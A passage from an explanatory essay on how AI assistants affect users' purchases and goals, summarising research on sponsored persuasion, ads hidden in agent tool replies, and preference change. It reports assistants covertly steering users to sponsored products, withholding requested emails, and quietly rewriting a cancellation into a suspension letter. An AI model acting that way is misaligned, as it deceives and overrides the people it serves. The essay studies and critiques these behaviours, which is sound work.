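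The shoppers and their values are invented, and all the cases follow one template. The harmful version also needed an explicit instruction to mislead. The test shows that a company could use questions this way and that the result would be hard to detect, but it gives no reason to think assistants ask such questions unprompted.

### What people do when an assistant promotes a product

A biased recommendation matters less if people ignore it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether they do in two preregistered experiments, with plans and predictions published beforehand. The 2,012 participants, all regular eBook readers, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, so a person choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of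 the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page and the others talked to one of five leading language models.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with a model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
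| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with a model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from search to chat made little difference by itself. Persuasion nearly tripled the share of sponsored choices, and the labels did not significantly reduce that share. The models wrote an average of 67 more words about sponsored books than about unsponsored ones. Sponsored choices were most strongly associated with caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them, and less with praise for the sponsored ones. The researchers did not assign these techniques, so they can't be sure which of them caused the choices.

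#### Created wants and redirected wants

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take one dollar. Across the five groups, between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent kept the book, and no two groups differed significantly.

This helps distinguish two possible effects of persuasion. It *creates* a want if it leads someone who would have preferred the dollar to want a book, and it *redirects* a want if it changes which book someone wants when they would have wanted one anyway. If the models had created many new wants, more people should have turned down the dollar after a persuasive chat than after a search. If the models had pressured people into taking books they didn't care for, fewer people should have turned it down. The result fits redirection better than either of these explanations.

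This is weak evidence, though, because the study may have been too small to detect a difference. Persuasion moved about 39 in every 100 people to a sponsored book. If 35 per cent of readers normally keep their book, and those 39 were only half as likely to do so, the overall share keeping their book would fall by just 7 points, which a study with groups of about 400 could easily miss. The experiment also required everyone to choose a book, so it could not show whether an assistant can give someone the idea of buying books.

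Salvi and colleagues take the result as a sign of genuine conviction, since people stood by persuaded choices as often as by others. But around two-thirds of people in every group preferred a dollar to a book, even though the catalogue's average price was 7.40 dollars. Any conviction the models produced was therefore usually too weak to make people give up a dollar.

Then the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. After an ordinary search it fell by only 1.2 points, which was not significant. Most of those who had kept the book did so again, but for some, learning how they had come to choose it was a reason to give it up, which is close to what Christman's test is about.

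Redirection supports the argument's third premise, that acting on a desire advances another party's end, more than it supports the fourth. A reader who wanted a novel and left with a sponsored one still pursued her own goal, but a seller influenced how she met it. In the holiday case, the feed gives the woman the wish for a resort, and a sponsored assistant could then determine which resort she books. The advertiser could not count on her booking if the assistant searched for the lowest price, but a commission would make that booking much more likely.

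### Sellers who address the assistant itself

A seller can also influence an assistant that is loyal to the user, through the information the assistant receives, which may be misleading. Assistants often call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting models to services such as a shop's search. The tool's reply goes to the model, so the user learns about an advertisement in the reply, and any label on that advertisement, only if the model passes them on.

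*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports a census of such tools taken in November 2026. Only 579 of 101,363 openly accessible servers (0.57 per cent) showed evidence of advertising, which is a lower bound because many other servers require a login. Of 6,499 ads, only 9.3 per cent carried an explicit sponsored label, and 65 per cent of the links hid their destination. Requests to buy something returned substantially different ads from requests that only named the subject, but the labelling stayed the same.

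Ordinary web pages can sway shopping agents too. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) studies how agents respond to prices, reviews, positions and badges. According to Columbia Business School's summary of the research, agents chose a product less often if it had a "Sponsored" badge and more often if it had an "Overall Pick" badge. GPT-4.1 also favoured products on the left of the page, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right.

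However, Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, suggest that when people delegate a search, the product details displayed may matter more than placement, and that position bias depends on how someone has configured the agent. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) reports that design tricks meant for people also swayed six leading models as they used web pages. More reasoning changed which tricks worked best but did not remove the bias.

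If agents avoid products with a sponsored badge, as these findings suggest, sellers have an incentive to leave the badge off. Platforms can also sell or award a badge that agents trust.

### Advertising in current assistants and the case for it

According to Maier and colleagues, Google began showing ads to desktop users in May 2025 in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that accompany search results. By December, it had extended the ads to eleven more countries. OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an audit that found ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, separate from the generated text.

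That arrangement is more like a newspaper with advertisements beside its articles than like the assistants in the flight and book experiments, whose instructions included the sponsorship. The experiments show what could happen if a company moved sponsorship into the answer, and why users would be unlikely to notice, but they do not describe ChatGPT's ads.

There is a serious argument for advertising. Language models cost a lot to run, and Salvi and colleagues note that usage continues to grow faster than revenue. If subscriptions had to cover the full cost, people who couldn't afford one might go without a good assistant. Ads can also be useful to the people who see them. In 16 of Li's 40 cases, the sponsored product was the best one for the shopper. An early test, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), found that serving ads lowered a chatbot's performance by only about 2 per cent on certain benchmarks.

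Wu and colleagues answer that free access is worth less if the assistant serves its users less well. In the Palm Bay booking, the woman overpays by 700 dollars, of which the provider receives 290. A year's subscription at 20 dollars a month would have cost her 240 dollars, so a single steered purchase can cost a user far more than the free access it funds. The payday-loan results also suggest that steering could do the most harm to people with little money, whom free access is supposed to help. The argument from free access is therefore much stronger for ads that stay outside the answer than for payments that change it.

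### Remedies and their limits

Disclosure is the usual legal response. The US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure, and Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires that users be able to tell that an item is advertising, who is behind it and why it was shown to them. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching this information to every paid item in a tool's reply, so that the app can display it whatever the model writes. But the book experiment suggests that many people would follow the advice even after seeing the label, and users couldn't learn from a product label that the assistant had failed to ask about noise.

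Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest going further, by separating recommendations from commercial aims, having independent auditors review system prompts, or limiting the persuasive techniques shopping agents may use.

**User-owned agents** would remove the conflict at its source. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, argue for agents that users control, in place of agents run by the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce. They think this would require market regulation, open standards, and public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) is designed to test such agents when the user's intentions change, when a platform acts as an intermediary, and when the user's consent limits what they may do. Unlabelled ads in its tools or badges on a shop's page could still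 influence a user-owned agent. Someone would also have to pay for the agent, which leads back to the case for advertising.

**Duties of loyalty** are modeled on the relationship between a client and a professional. A lawyer or trustee must put the client or beneficiary first, and generally may not profit from a conflict of interest without informed consent. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* points out that a real estate agent can't represent both the buyer, who wants a low price, and the seller, who wants a high one, and that AI agents have no such constraints. The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* makes a similar comparison and doubts that an agent can serve its users if it is controlled by a company that profits from manipulating them.

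Such a duty would have to bind the company, since software cannot be sued. It would apply to all five steps in the Palm Bay case, including the search and the questions, which disclosure does not cover. Proving a breach would be hard because a single transcript may not reveal it; Li's two headphone shoppers had identical conversations. A regulator could run the same requests many times with different sponsors and check whether the recommendations favor the sponsors. A company could also weaken the duty by burying consent in terms of service that few people read.

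Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The article also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

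The harm condition excludes most of the cases in this section. A model that secretly talks a reader into a different novel may well be deceptive, but the reader loses a few dollars at most. Palm Bay would probably not meet the condition either. The Act's preamble adds that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not harmful manipulation in themselves. The payday-loan case comes much closer to meeting the condition, since the user is in financial distress and the loan could make that worse. A regulator would still have to show that the assistant exploited the user's situation or used a prohibited technique, rather than just giving bad advice.

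## When an assistant fills in or writes the user's goals

An assistant with no sponsor gains nothing by sending the woman to Palm Bay, but it can still affect which goal she pursues. A loose wish has to become a plan, and the assistant may turn it into one before she does. It can weaken her *authorship* of the goal, meaning how far the goal is her own, by filling in a vague request with its own defaults, acting before she has time to reconsider, continuing to serve a wish she has given up, or writing the goal for her. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on how people interact with computers, lists identity and authorship among four areas of ethical risk when AI becomes involved in how people see themselves.

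### Defaults and speed

Suppose she has said nothing about beaches and asks only for a relaxing week away with her sister. The assistant must decide what counts as relaxing, how much to spend and how to weigh the sisters' tastes. With the invented ratings below, how it weighs their tastes determines where they go.

| Holiday | Woman's rating | Sister's rating | Sum | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
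| Resort | 9 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Camping | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |

Adding the sisters' ratings favours the resort, while a rule that protects whichever sister would enjoy the trip less favours camping. An assistant that answers only "the resort" has also decided how to weigh the sisters' preferences, and they may never learn that there was another way to do it.

*Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) found that language models, given several users with conflicting preferences, typically produced a single recommendation without first asking how to combine them. When the researchers made it explicit that this choice belonged to the users, the models overwhelmingly left it to them. A simple instruction can therefore change the behaviour, but an assistant that asked about every unspecified detail would be tiresome, and most such details matter little. The assistant's default matters more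 when the user has no preference yet and takes the first suggestion to be what she meant.

Speed can have a similar effect. Booking a holiday herself might take the woman several evenings, and on one of them she might remember the training course. If an assistant hears her say she needs a break and books a room within a minute, she loses that time to reconsider. Even if she can cancel, she will now go if she does nothing.

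In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) say that such systems *intercept* a person's initiatives by anticipating what the person would do and doing it first. Gabriel and colleagues' requirement that an assistant act in line with its user's expectations doesn't prevent this, because the woman may recognise the booking as something she could well have done, although she never decided to do it. Schiller and colleagues' argument is conceptual, without data. They accept that skipping steps also removes distractions, and someone who would have spent those evenings comparing identical rooms has lost nothing.

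### Memory of an earlier direction

Suppose the woman has planned the resort holiday with her assistant for weeks, and the assistant has stored how much she is looking forward to the trip. She then decides to pay for the training course after all and asks the assistant to write to the hotel and cancel. It instead writes a polite email asking to move the booking to the autumn. She skims the email and sends it.

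Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, describes *relational schema lock-in*, in which an assistant builds a picture of its user from past exchanges and then, without the user's permission, lets it override what the user is asking for now. This is the reverse of sycophancy, in which an assistant gives too much weight to what the user is saying at the moment.

Yang had six models each talk for ten rounds with a simulated executive about the executive's decision to remove a senior employee called Alex. The executive then asked for a message that reversed the direction of the conversation, such as a letter offering Alex the job back. GPT-5.5 wrote all 45 messages requested of it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote only 4 of 45 and usually asked for an explanation first. The earlier conversation caused the resistance, since five of the models wrote all 130 messages when Yang sent them the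 same requests without it.

The models did not always follow the instruction when they wrote the message. Of the 197 messages they delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, most of which softened the tone. In another test, a founder who had been preparing to list a company on the stock market decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses included an email that stated this decision. In 45, the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause, a delay or a plan to resume the listing later.

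Some of this resistance is defensible. The simulated executive reversed a serious decision without giving a reason, and a good colleague might also have asked why. But quietly rewriting the letter, unlike asking, takes the decision away from the executive.

Yang ran an experiment with 360 American adults to find out what people do with such a letter. Each managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to other investors. When the main backer withdrew $6,000, every participant chose to pull out and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's replies, which differed between six groups.

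| Assistant's response | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing | Said at the end that they wanted suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% | 43.3% |
| Questioned the decision, citing the person's own earlier reason | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% | 64.5% |
| Questioned it without citing that reason | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Offered its view and gave it only if invited | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% | 57.4% |
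| Openly resisted | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% | 59.6% |
| Wrote a letter suspending the investment instead | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% | 70.0% |

Three-quarters of the people who received the altered letter sent it. They felt no more pressure to change their minds than people whose assistant had done as they asked. Of the 45 who sent it, 11 said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel.

The money was imaginary, and participants could request changes to the letter but not edit it themselves. The shared history came from a single session, so the experiment did not test a memory built up over months. Still, it suggests that people may miss an altered instruction even when they have the final say over sending it. It also shows that asking permission has a drawback. When the assistant merely offered its view, the share of people who carried out their decision fell from 88.3 to 60.7 per cent, about as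 far as when it openly resisted.

### Drafts that change the writer's mind

The other 34 people who sent the altered letter said at the end that they wanted to suspend the investment. Some may have come to want this because the letter said it, and others may have been explaining to themselves what they had already sent. Yang asked what they wanted only after they had sent it, so the experiment can't separate the two. Many were undecided to begin with, since 43.3 per cent ended up wanting suspension even when the assistant complied. The altered letter raised that share by about 27 percentage points.

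Writing suggestions can also shift opinions. In a 2023 experiment that Yang cites, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. The assistant influenced both the views in their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) likewise notes that suggestions can affect the opinions people express even when they keep final approval of the text.

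The size of such effects is uncertain. In a 2025 meta-analysis, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found that the persuasive effect of language models varied substantially between studies. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately slanted their assistant, and an ordinary assistant may have no consistent slant on whether someone should change jobs or learn to sail. But someone who asks for help putting a half-formed aim into words has less to compare the draft with than someone who already holds an opinion.

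### Goals written by a model

*Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model writes the whole goal. Early in 2026, 470 American adults who had not yet made any New Year's resolutions wrote at least 100 words reflecting on the past year. The researchers then randomly divided them into two groups. One group wrote three personal goals based on their reflections. The other retyped, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, so that both groups did a similar amount of typing.

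The model's goals were much better formed than the self-written ones, judged by the common standard that a goal should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. A second model gave the machine-written goals an average score of 4.69 out of 5 and the self-written ones 3.70. Human raters who checked 90 of the goals found a similar gap.

People nevertheless felt less attached to them. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

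| Rating | Self-written goals | Model-written goals |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological ownership | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| Importance | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Confidence in achieving the goal | 5.70 | 4.98 |
| Difficulty | 4.66 | 4.09 |
| Clarity | 6.07 | 6.18 |

*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a goal is "mine". People who wrote their own goals reported more of it than people with model-written goals, by 1.38 standard deviations (|d|). If both sets of ratings followed bell curves, a random person from the first group would report more ownership than a random person from the second about five times in six. Clarity was the only measure on which the groups did not differ significantly. Chi and colleagues had predicted that better-formed goals would make people at least as confident of achieving them, but people were less confident.

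Two weeks later, 332 of the participants returned. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8 per cent said they had acted on at least two of their three goals, compared with 46.6 per cent of those with model-written goals. People also remembered the model's goals less accurately, although these contained more numbers and deadlines. Their sense of ownership had hardly changed, so two weeks were not enough for them to see the goals as their own.

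#### Whether ownership explains the difference

Chi and colleagues used a *mediation analysis* to test whether weaker ownership accounts for weaker motivation. It splits the effect of authorship into a part that runs through ownership and a remainder:

total effect = (effect of authorship on ownership × link between ownership and the outcome) + remainder

Model-written goals lowered commitment by 1.52 points in total and ownership by 2.03 points. The published results imply that, within each group, each extra point of ownership went with about 0.64 points more commitment. Lower ownership therefore accounts for about 1.3 points (2.03 × 0.64), or roughly 85 per cent, of the gap in commitment. By the same method, ownership accounted for all of the gap in importance and in confidence. None of these differences was explained by how well formed the goals were.

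The result for whether people acted was weaker. Ownership accounted for 32 per cent of the effect, but the estimate was so imprecise that the true share could be close to zero.

The main limit of this analysis is that the researchers randomly assigned who wrote the goals, but not how much ownership people felt. If the model wrote a running goal for someone with bad knees, she would not feel that the goal was hers and would not run, both because the goal didn't suit her. Chi and colleagues point out that they measured ownership before anyone could act on the goals, so acting on a goal can't have created the feeling of owning it. But a poor fit could still explain both low ownership and inaction. The researchers did not measure how well the goals suited people, and the model had only what each person had written in one short reflection.

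The experiment also had no group that received goals from a friend or a coach. It shows that people care less about goals someone else gives them, but not how much it matters that a machine wrote them. A group that picked three goals from ten suggestions would help show whether people care less because the goals fit them poorly or because they did not write the goals themselves.

The loss of commitment through weaker ownership was about 55 per cent larger for people with little general confidence in their own abilities than for confident people. Chi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people with little confidence are also the most likely to ask AI for help with their goals.

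#### Why weak ownership may protect people

These results count against the argument that assistants will leave people pursuing goals that are not their own, because people pursued goals less when a model supplied them. If that holds generally, people will tend to lose interest in goals that aren't theirs, and the typical harm will be a forgotten plan, such as one to run three times a week.

However, the participants knew that they had not written the goals. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated their authorship of the goals at 36 on average, against 95 in the other group. The woman in the holiday case, by contrast, would have said the resort was her own idea. A weak sense of ownership doesn't protect people from goals whose origin they don't notice.

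The goals in the experiment also depended on the person's own effort, yet almost half of those who returned had acted on two or more of the goals they were given. Exercising or studying takes sustained motivation, but a person can approve a booking with one tap while barely caring about it. In Yang's experiment, where acting took only a click, most people sent a letter they had not asked for. As assistants take over more of the work, people will therefore probably act on more goals that aren't their own, even without being committed to them.

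### What people hand over to Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Claude models screened and rated the conversations, so that researchers could study patterns without reading private exchanges. They looked for three kinds of distortion:

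- *Reality distortion*, in which a conversation leads the user to false beliefs. For example, the assistant confirms that the user's colleagues are conspiring against them.
- *Value judgment distortion*, in which the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant, for instance by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- *Action distortion*, in which the assistant makes personal decisions for the user or scripts what the user does, such as every message to someone they are dating.

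A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the ratings mostly measure the *potential* for distortion. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three severe kinds, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

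About 270 conversations, or 0.018 per cent, showed signs that an action distortion had actually happened. Typically, users had sent a partner, a relative or someone they were dating a message that Claude had drafted, and then regretted it. Some said "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition. These people had a goal, such as saving a relationship, and felt that the assistant's words had replaced their own way of pursuing it.

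The researchers found no confirmed distortion of value judgments in this sample, but their method could easily miss it. It detects a distortion only if the user recognises it and says so in the same conversation. A user who adopts the assistant's harsh view of her brother has no reason to complain, because the view now seems to be her own. If she comes to regret it a year later, she is unlikely to return to the old conversation to say so.

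#### Approval and its limits

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions. Approval stayed high when conversations showed signs that users had adopted false beliefs, but fell well below average when they showed signs, often including regret, of distorted actions or value judgments.

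This fits the earlier concern that training on users' approval can reward influencing them. It doesn't establish that users prefer to hand over their judgement, since nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. Sharma and colleagues also found that choosing the answers a reward model scored highest did little to change the share of disempowering ones, which suggests that ordinary training does little to correct the problem.

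Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes both the assistant they studied and the models that did the rating. The team published its instructions to the models, so others can repeat the analysis on another assistant, but outsiders cannot check the original conversations. The validation was also fairly lenient. It found that more than 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing topics than as exact counts.

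### Deference by choice

Relying on someone else's judgement is often sensible. A patient can leave the choice of drug to a doctor and still get the treatment she wants. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowerment only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that conflict with their values.

People can ask an assistant to hold them to an earlier decision. Yang describes a programmer who wanted to learn a project's design and told an assistant at the start not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant behaved outwardly like those that resisted the executive, but it was following a rule the user had set.

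Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that served their best interests. Once the AI reliably made better decisions than they did, deciding for themselves would lead to worse results, so they would stop and gradually lose the ability to decide. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make them well.

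Losing a skill doesn't always reduce autonomy, though. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They make an exception for skills that people need to see the world accurately or to recognise and act on what matters to them. Working out what one wants is surely such a skill, so Krook's worry is strongest when an assistant supplies goals and much weaker when it finds routes or prices. He also assumes that no benefit could compensate for lost autonomy, but someone who lets an assistant plan her meals to have more time to paint could reasonably disagree.

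### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant could help people form goals without writing the goals for them. Chi and colleagues describe two studies from 2026 by Schimpf and colleagues that tested this. In one, chatbots gave people guidance, suggestions and feedback while they worked on their own goals. This improved the goals but not people's commitment to them or their intention to act. In the other, an AI coach helped people with career goals. After two weeks, they had made more progress than people with no support, but no more than people who answered a matching written questionnaire. The coach's distinctive effect was to make people feel accountable to it.

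Questions can help, and much of the benefit may come from thinking about the answers, whoever or whatever asks. This supports the idea that coaching clarifies a goal, but gives little reason to expect more from an AI coach than from a good worksheet. Questions can also steer people, as Li's headphone test showed.

Chi and colleagues recommend that users write the first draft of their goals and let the model suggest revisions. They also propose that apps ask, "Does this feel like your goal?", and help the user rework any goal that doesn't. They have not tested either idea. Their experiment compared only goals written entirely by the person with goals written entirely by the model, and most real use probably falls between the two.

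### Which choices people can hand over

This matters little for many purchases. Abdollahpouri and colleagues distinguish *delegable* choices from *experiential* ones, which depend on what the person feels or discovers. They classify a choice by whether the person can state what they want in advance, whether a machine can check the result, and how serious or hard to reverse a mistake would be. The table gives some of their examples.

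| Choice | Can state the want in advance | Machine can check the result | Stakes | Suitable delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the usual printer paper | High | High | Low | Full |
| Book a nonstop return flight under 500 dollars | High | High | Low | High |
| Pick a family health-insurance plan | Medium | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Find a gift for a sister's birthday | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
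| Find a dress for a summer wedding | Low | Low | Low | Minimal |
| Plan a honeymoon in Japan | Low | Low | High | Minimal |

The dress and insurance examples show that the stakes alone don't determine how much of a choice to leave to an agent. A bad dress does far less harm than bad insurance, yet Abdollahpouri and colleagues would leave less of the dress choice to an agent. People often find out what kind of dress they want by looking at dresses, so an agent that chose one for them would also replace the process that forms their preference. Choices like this are where delegation most threatens users' authorship of their own goals.

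Theirs is a position paper without an experiment, and keeping entertainment among the choices people make themselves suits their employer, Spotify.

A survey suggests that people make a similar distinction. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI, asking about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than mental health, physical health or professional work. They were less willing to automate a task if they expected to lose personal fulfilment. Many favoured letting AI do much of the work while they kept some involvement, oversight or the final decision.

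These are stated preferences about imagined tasks, and people may delegate more once an assistant is convenient. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, trust was the factor most strongly linked to willingness to delegate. A user can come to trust an assistant's competence more without asking whether the goal is still hers.

People also sometimes regret delegating the kinds of task they are most willing to hand over. Wheeler and colleagues found that communication was among these, yet the regret in the Claude conversations was mostly about personal messages. This is probably because messages differ in how clearly the sender knows what to say beforehand. A tenant can say exactly what an email about a leaking tap should achieve and check that it does so, but someone apologising to a partner may only discover what she means by trying to write it.

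## Which of a person's changing wants an assistant should serve

In a simpler version of the earlier thought experiment about Alice, whose assistant soothed her worries, she has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use her case to ask which of a person's wishes a system should follow when those wishes change. Unlike the woman in the holiday case, Alice told her assistant in advance what to do about her later wish, so it can't obey either request without disobeying the other.

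### The case for each want

The assistant has a strong reason to serve Alice's earlier want, because she gave the instruction for exactly this situation. People who doubt that they can keep a rule often ask someone else to enforce it, an arrangement that the economist Thomas Schelling studied. An assistant might do this better than a friend, since it can commit to a plan as long as Alice can't switch it off. If it gave in the first time she asked, the instruction would have been useless to her.

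There is also a case for granting Alice's request for the burger, because the Alice who asks for it is the one who will eat it or go without. Her doctor may have told her she has recovered, or she may have found that the strict rule makes her miserable. An assistant that always refused would treat a past decision as final. But an assistant can't easily tell a change of mind from a craving that will pass in an hour, and by the next morning Alice may again agree with her original instruction.

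A third candidate is the want she would have had without the assistant. This matters most in the version with the soothing assistant, because there the assistant helped produce her request. But nobody can observe what she would have wanted, and it might have been no better. Without any assistant, she might have given up on healthy food within a week because of fast-food advertising.

### Eight objectives

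In Carroll and colleagues' model, each version of a user scores events in her own way. In the table below, *r*(*t*, θ) is the score that version θ gives to what happens at step *t*. The user begins as θ₀, is θₜ at step *t* and ends as θ_H. π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. Each sum runs over all the steps.

| Objective | What the system maximises | Reason for it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
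| Real-time | Σ *r*(*t*, θₜ) | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system can gain by changing the person |
| Final | Σ *r*(*t*, θ_H) | People judge better in hindsight | Only the last version counts, however the system produced it |
| Initial | Σ *r*(*t*, θ₀) | Later changes can't raise the score | It can block welcome changes and still cause unwelcome ones |
| Natural shifts | Σ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ given π₀) × *r*(*t*, θ) | People also change without the system | It gives up on helping them change for the better |
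| Constrained real-time | Σ *r*(*t*, θₜ), using only policies that leave the person's natural course unchanged | It rules out influence altogether | Little besides inaction may qualify |
| Myopic | *r*(*t*, θₜ), one step at a time | The system ignores future gains from influence | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | Σ *r*(*t*, θ*), for one chosen version θ* | One version may be the right judge | Someone has to choose that version |
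| ParetoUD | No single sum; every version must score the result at least as high as inaction | No version of the person loses | Often only inaction qualifies |

"UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, the requirement that every version agrees. "Pareto" means that, among the policies that pass, the system also may not pick one if another would be better for some version and worse for none.

Developers choose among these objectives even if they never discuss the choice. Training on clicks amounts to choosing the real-time objective, and Carroll and colleagues find rough matches for others. Training on ratings that people give after reading a chatbot's answer resembles using the final objective. A developer who recorded a user's wishes once and then trained an assistant on that record would be using something like the initial objective. These matches rely on simplifying assumptions.

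The privileged objective makes a calm and fully informed Alice the judge of which wants to serve. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity, which was to aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". But nobody can make a real person calm and fully informed and then ask her what she wants. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who developed a related idea in 1952, thought that an ideal judge would have to be omniscient.

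### The poet who comes to hate poetry

An assistant that serves a user's initial want can still change the user, even though it gains nothing if the user's later scores rise. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and scores each step of that life at −10.

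Suppose each step is a year, and that before he starts, Derek scores a year as a poet at +10. Years without poetry score 0. Both figures are invented.

| Ten years of Derek's life | Scored by Derek before he starts | Scored by Derek as he lives them |
|---|---|---|
| As a poet | 100 | −100 |
| Without poetry | 0 | 0 |

An assistant that maximises the initial objective makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him for all ten years. It counts only the first column of scores, so it would do the same even if he came to score each year at −1,000.

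A defender of this objective could reply that Derek accepted unhappiness in advance. That would be a good reply if he still wanted to write, but he agreed to suffer for something he cared about, and he no longer cares about it. Carroll and colleagues think it seems wrong for a system to keep someone constantly dissatisfied for the sake of a goal he has given up.

The best policy under the final objective keeps Derek writing until the last step and then stops. Stopping restores his old ambition, and with that ambition he approves of all the years of writing he hated.

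A system can satisfy a want by replacing it. In another example, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. His assistant can raise his aim to three by making him anxious about dehydration. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, but his new self scores the result at −5 because he worries more and still misses his target.

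Serving the wants a person starts with can also keep them as they are. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial wishes of a user, Charlie. If Charlie approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought at the start, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when a system recorded his wishes, it would keep showing him conspiracy videos and steer him back if he began to recover. Recording his wishes again might not help, because by then he would ask for more of the same.

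The same thing could happen in a cooking game where doing a task makes a player enjoy it more. A player who cares only about delivering finished plates might pick up an onion because it would help the team's score. A robot serving her initial wants would have reason to block her, because she might come to like handling onions.

The next table gives the policies that Carroll and colleagues report as best under each objective for Derek, Bob and Diana. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy videos, and Diana is sedentary, but an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. If several policies tie for best under an objective, the table lists the one the researchers consider least desirable.

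| Objective | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| Final | Convert him | Make him write until the last step | Nudge her |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Natural shifts | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Constrained real-time | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |
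| Myopic | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Privileged, judged by the original self | Leave him alone | Make him a poet | Leave her alone |
| Privileged, judged by the changed self | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her alone |

No row matches the view that an assistant should leave Bob and Derek alone but nudge Diana. Bob's and Diana's numbers are identical, so a formula of this kind could treat them differently only if it used information that the scores leave out, such as whether the influence works by misleading the person.

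### Why a rule of unanimity often permits only inaction

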